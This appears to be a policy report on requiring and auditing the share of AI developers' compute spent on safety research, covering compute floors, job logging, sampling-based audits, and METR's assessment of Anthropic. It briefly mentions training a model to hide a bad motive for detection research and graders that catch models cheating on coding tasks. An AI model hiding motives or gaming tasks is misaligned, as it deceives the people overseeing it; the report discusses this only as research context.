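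A waiting period is easier to check than a share, since there is no total to define and less work to classify. But Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a twentieth of the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggests for a similar rule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, so the company can presumably end it at any time.

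### Bills in Congress

No bill before Congress appears to set a share of compute for safety research. IFP describes three bills relevant to AI research inside companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential risk summaries, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend incident reporting to models that a company uses only internally, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers or violations. These bills could reveal a shortage of safety compute, but they wouldn't require developers to fix it.

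The AI Futures Project believes the government could already require companies to slow down, although it acknowledges some of its proposals may need Congress. But a reader commenting on its blog argues that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, which leaves only emergency powers that presidents have never used to control the pace of a technology. A permanent floor would be much safer from legal challenge if Congress wrote it into law.

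Such a law could also lead companies to treat the minimum as all they have to do. Amodei wants to prevent this by letting states require more and by keeping existing liability for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports a passage in which Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company. A developer that met a 25 percent floor but released a model carelessly would still be liable for the damage.

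### The case against fixed floors

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) observes that defending any of the "many flawed mechanisms" for pacing is much harder than supporting pacing itself, which is easy. Fixed floors have several flaws, which get worse as the percentage rises.

A higher floor gives companies more reason to relabel existing work as safety research. Mandatory publication discourages this more effectively than a definition would, but a company could still fill its quota with work it didn't mind sharing, such as old methods and minor product improvements.

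A company could also waste the compute. At $1.30 per GPU-hour, 25 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is worth about $5 billion a year. If its safety teams lacked the staff or ideas to use that much, they could meet the floor by repeating experiments or running evaluations far more often than necessary. Auditors who checked only whether the results were published would have no reason to object. Letting developers donate compute to outside researchers would help, but those researchers would also need staff and often access to the models.

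A safety floor alone could also reduce the services customers get, as in Gan's model. The 70 percent inference floor prevents this and would probably give OpenAI's customers more computing power than they have now, but they would wait longer for better models. If demand fell, the developer might have to cut prices or invent uses for the chips to reach 70 percent.

Finally, a fixed percentage ignores differences in risk between developers, as does the academics' proposal of one third. It would also give no credit to a company whose effective safety method needs fewer chips. Regulators could write exceptions, but each one would bring back some of the judgment that a simple floor was meant to avoid.

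These objections apply most strongly to a permanent floor of 25 percent and much less to the AI Futures Project's suggestion that companies and the government start by piloting a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent, especially at the bottom of that range. A 5 percent pilot would be a small burden on a developer, and it would show whether published safety research was any good and how companies tried to get around the rules. It would do almost nothing to slow capability research, so slowing that research would require a separate limit on it.

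## How an allocation could be verified

Even a 5 percent pilot would depend on the developer's own figures. Anyone checking them would need to know how much compute the developer has, how much of it went to each kind of job, and whether the jobs it called safety research really were safety research. Outsiders can estimate the total, and cloud companies can help sort jobs by type, but only someone with access to the developer's records can judge what a project was for.

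Lifland says auditors have to confirm that the developer used the compute they can see in the way it claims, and that it isn't using compute they can't see. Perfect records for nine data centres are of little use if the developer never disclosed a tenth. Lifland therefore thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs a verified inventory of chips as well as a verified split of compute between uses.

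### What outsiders and cloud companies can see

Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute from chip sales, data-centre power and spending. Epoch AI does this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It estimates the compute each company uses, which can differ greatly from what the company owns, because some developers rent most of their chips.

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so even if exactly 60,000 of them were known to be doing safety research, the safety share could be anything from 2.7 to 4.8 percent. But the estimates are good enough to detect a large lie. A developer can inflate its safety share by understating its total. If OpenAI had claimed to have only 500,000 H100-equivalents, the same 60,000 would have looked like 12 percent, but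 the claim would have been hard to believe because 500,000 is less than half the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

Compute rented from smaller suppliers is harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Other companies own or use the rest, and some of them could do work for a developer.

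A cloud company can see more, because the jobs run on its machines. Gan, citing Heim and colleagues (2024), says cloud providers can tell whether a workload is training or inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly passing data between them. Inference for customers uses smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. The provider can recognise these patterns without reading the developer's code or data.

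Knowing which jobs are training and which are inference doesn't reveal what share of compute is used for safety research. Dean and Larsen count evaluations, coding agents and a model's attempts during reinforcement learning as internal inference. An inference job could therefore be serving a paying customer, running a capability experiment or testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Similarly, training a model to hide a bad motive, so that researchers can practise detecting it, looks much like any other training run of the same size. A developer such as Anthropic also spreads its work over several cloud companies, so no single provider sees all of it. Some providers, including Google, compete with their customers in AI, which makes it awkward for them to audit those customers.

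Electrical measurements could reduce the need to trust the operator's description of a job. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a GPU drew when it was idle, training a model or running a finished one (inference). A detector built only from recordings of idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training. The detector must be built from a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. The method could help an auditor check that chips reported as idle or serving customers weren't training a new model, but it can't separate safety training from capability training.

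The United Nations (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or soon. That is optimistic if the operator wants to cheat. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, writes in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking workloads under a treaty aren't ready to deploy. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A developer that has agreed to an audit is much easier to check, because the auditor can start from the company's own records.

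| Source of evidence | Total compute | Kind of job | Whether safety work is really safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates | Within about a quarter either way for OpenAI, worse for some others | No | No |
| A cloud company's records | Accurate for its own machines | Training or inference | No |
| The developer's records | Accurate if nothing is missing | Yes | Yes, but auditors have to use judgment |

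### Logging every job

Dean and Larsen's procedure begins with a database of every job a company runs. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research entries also list the code and datasets, and inference entries give the model and the number of tokens. If a customer has asked the company not to keep the customer's data, the entry includes no transcript.

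The entries also link to one another. The entry for a research job identifies any jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it. If a researcher left an agent running overnight and it launched forty experiments, an auditor could trace all forty back to one project instead of finding forty jobs with no human owner. Entries for monitoring jobs identify the work being monitored, so an auditor could also use the database to calculate an overhead figure like OpenAI's.

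The developer also needs rules about what belongs in the log. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes such rules for laws that apply to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. The first rule is to count everything a developer spends on making a model, including failed experiments and discarded versions. The paper criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would let companies leave out discarded work.

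Their example of narrow accounting is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of a more powerful model, and the reported figure did not include the cost of developing that model.

The same omission would raise a safety share. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for research, including 4 for safety and 20 for failed capability experiments. Its safety share is 6.7 percent of research compute. If it leaves out the failed experiments, the share rises to 10 percent.

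Casper and colleagues would let developers exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if they give a rigorous justification that an auditor can check. A company would use this label to reduce its total under a compute threshold, or to increase its safety share under a safety floor. Since the company gains in both cases by calling more of its work safety, requiring a written justification is useful under either rule.

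Itemised reports would also allow estimates where exact figures aren't available. For example, a developer that pays to use another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute its queries take. It would list an estimate and the method behind it, much as companies estimate the value of some assets in their financial accounts.

### From the log to a published split

The next step is to convert all chips to one unit. In one of Dean and Larsen's sample entries, a researcher uses 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.53 H100-hours per GB200-hour, that is about 243,000 H100-hours. If a safety team had used 96,000 H100-hours in the same period, it would have had half of the combined GPU-hours but only 28 percent of the computing power. An auditor who skipped the conversion would miss the kind of disadvantage that the New Yorker reported at OpenAI, where the Superalignment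 team was said to have the oldest hardware.

The company then uses AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, and counts work that improves capabilities as capability research even if it improves safety too. It also estimates how much compute was idle.

Dean and Larsen give two example results. The left column describes a company developing at full speed, and the right describes the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research.

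| Use | Full speed | After moving compute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training has its own row because it helps make stronger models. Adding it to capability research gives 66 percent at full speed and 20 percent afterwards. Non-capability research could include work other than safety research, so 4 percent is the most this company could claim for safety research under the rule.

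Next, the company publishes the split, lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and describes its random sample of about 30 non-capability projects. A project's chance of being picked on each draw is proportional to its compute, so one that uses 5 percent of the non-capability compute would be five times as likely to be picked as one that uses 1 percent.

If a tenth of the non-capability compute were really capability research, at least one of the 30 draws would have a 96 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be 45 percent. The auditor should draw the sample, since a company could keep redrawing until it got projects it liked.

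Finally, a third party audits the disclosure. To check whether the company described its projects honestly, the auditor would need to look at some of the code, follow the links in the database and talk to the researchers, because one or two pages of project descriptions aren't enough to judge from. The auditor would also have to compare the database with records the research teams don't control, such as cloud invoices or power readings. If a company pays for 100,000 chips and its log covers 90,000, it has to explain the difference.

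Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. But most of the proposal resembles ordinary bookkeeping, and a company that schedules work across several types of chip must already record much of the information required for the log.

### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have a lot to gain by getting around it. They worry most about capability research that a company classifies as something else, and about useful work done on compute outside the company's own books. Both can happen without anyone lying; for example, a team that gets more compute when its project counts as safety research will tend to see the project that way. Dean and Larsen suggest that the company state explicitly in each report that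 it isn't doing either.

They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. Their summary of that argument doesn't specify what the 6 percent is a share of. The most natural reading is all compute, since every other figure in their example is a share of all compute, but it could also mean 6 percent of capability research or 6 percent of each category. The table shows what each reading would imply for a company that reports a safety share of 4 or 6 percent of all compute and uses 64 percent for capability research.

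| What the 6 percent is a fraction of | Largest error, in percentage points | True share if the company reports 4% | True share if the company reports 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 | 0% to 10% | 0% to 12% |
| Capability research | 3.8 | 0.2% to 7.8% | 2.2% to 9.8% |
| Each category | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8% to 4.2% | 5.6% to 6.4% |

On the first reading, the audit couldn't rule out that a company reporting 4 or 6 percent did no safety research at all. The second reading is little better at 4 percent, because capability research is sixteen times as large as the safety category, and mislabeling a small fraction of it as safety could account for the whole reported share. Anthropic's reported 6 percent of research compute is about 3.6 percent of its total compute, so the 4 percent column is the closer match. An auditor could confirm a share this small only on the third reading.

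The same error matters much less for large shares. Dean and Larsen discuss a 15 percent cap on capability research. With an error of 6 percentage points, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which is still less than a third of the 64 percent in their example. A company that reported meeting a 25 percent floor for safety research might be using 19 percent, but not zero.

An error estimate for a cap on capability research may also be too pessimistic for a safety floor. Under a cap, a company gains by hiding capability research anywhere, so the auditor has to account for every chip. If the rule is a safety floor instead, the company gains mainly by exaggerating its safety research, and the auditor can concentrate on the small part of the log that the company has labelled as safety.

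Compute missing from the books changes the safety share only slightly in that case. If a company reports 4 percent and has hidden 6 percent of its true total, the real share is 3.8 percent. Mislabelled projects matter more, but the random sample limits how much mislabelling could go undetected. If auditors examine 30 draws and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that less than about a tenth of the safety compute is mislabelled. If both errors were that large, the true share would still be about 3.4 percent.

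An auditor probably could confirm that a company uses at least 3 percent of its compute for safety research, even if the auditor couldn't measure capability research to within 6 percentage points. This depends on the auditor recognising mislabelled projects. If the auditor recognised only half of them, a clean sample would rule out only mislabelling above about 19 percent, and the lower limit on the safety share would fall to about 3 percent.

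Experts disagree about whether some work counts as safety research, and auditing a larger sample will not resolve those cases. If a fifth of a company's safety compute went to graders that catch cheating on coding tasks, one auditor could count all of that compute as safety research and another could count none of it. The company and the auditor would have to agree beforehand on how to classify such work, or report it separately.

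### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No outsider appears to have audited the share of compute that a leading developer uses for safety research, but METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what a company will show an outsider. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

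*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR says Anthropic gave it internal figures, including training compute in each domain. METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, not checking the 6 percent. But its access shows that a developer can share some of its compute figures with an outside organisation without publishing them.

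METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but its access was limited. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews rather than trying the unreleased models itself. In an allocation audit, the right to decline requests would be a serious weakness, because a company could refuse access to the projects it had mislabelled. The auditor would at least need to publish how many requests the company had refused.

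Inside access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report and thought it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. A similar gap could easily arise when a company reports the share of its compute that goes to safety research. It might privately estimate that share at between 3 and 7 percent and publish 6.

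METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

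Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

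The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade also failed to obtain the redacted material. Its chair, Liam Byrne, had made a request about the redactions. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

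Redactions need not be as damaging for an audit of compute. Anthropic has already published its safety share, so an auditor could confirm or reject the figure without revealing how the company trains its models. Descriptions of individual projects are more sensitive, so a company could give the auditor full descriptions and publish shorter ones, as long as the auditor was free to report that a redaction had hidden a mislabelled project.

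Verification would also need enough staff. With two weeks for each disclosure, a team the size of METR's would have about 200 working hours. If it reviewed thirty projects, it could spend less than seven hours on each and would have no time left to count chips or check invoices. A quarterly audit, or a larger team, seems more realistic than a full check every two weeks.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers for resources as well as access. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.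 Companies pay for their own financial audits too, but those auditors answer to professional rules and regulators. Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. This could give AI auditors similar oversight.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor the split of compute, verify safety practices and report incidents. Unlike METR's assessment, which ended after eleven weeks, a permanent arrangement would let evaluators follow the share of compute used for safety before, during and after a large training run. They could also notice if a project's description changed shortly before compute was counted.

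Having more than one organisation do this would help. Two evaluators could separately classify the same 30 projects and publish how often they disagreed. This would give the public its first real measure of how much a safety share depends on who classifies the projects. But the plan will add little to METR's assessment if Anthropic can redact the results.

### Auditing OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have been easier to audit in one respect than a pledge of a share of current compute, because it was a share of a total fixed in July 2023. If OpenAI had defined "secured", an auditor could have calculated that total just once, from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and the records of chips in use. The only choice that could have changed the total much was whether to include chips due to arrive later.

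Auditing the whole company would not have helped in later years. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6 percent of that is about 104,000. That is five times the 20,600 that equaled a fifth of its compute at the end of 2023. The auditor would have had to start from the projects that OpenAI counted toward the pledge and add up their GPU-hours.

Suppose OpenAI had promised a fifth of its 2023 machines in every year of the pledge. Based on the figure for the end of 2023, that would have been about 180 million GPU-hours a year. If the New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent was a share of the 2023 total, the Superalignment team was getting about 9 million to 18 million a year. Disputes about chip conversion or borderline projects could not have accounted for a gap that large. OpenAI would have had to show that other teams had used more than 160 million GPU-hours a year on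 aligning superintelligence, and the auditor could have asked it to list that work.

The result would have been less clear under the 5 percent reading, which requires about 45 million GPU-hours a year. OpenAI would have needed only 27 million to 36 million of those from other teams, so the result could have depended on what OpenAI meant by aligning superintelligence. An auditor would have needed a written answer on whether training an automated alignment researcher counted, and whether any of the safety work on ChatGPT did.

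If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, an auditor couldn't have found a shortfall in the first. But the auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had a written schedule, whether the team knew about it, and whether the company was setting aside capacity for 2026 and 2027.

Under any of these readings, an auditor could have used OpenAI's quarterly budgets and the team's flex requests to find out how many GPU-hours the team asked for, how many it received and who refused its requests. Quarterly reports would also have shown when the shortage began, which Kahn's sources disagreed about.
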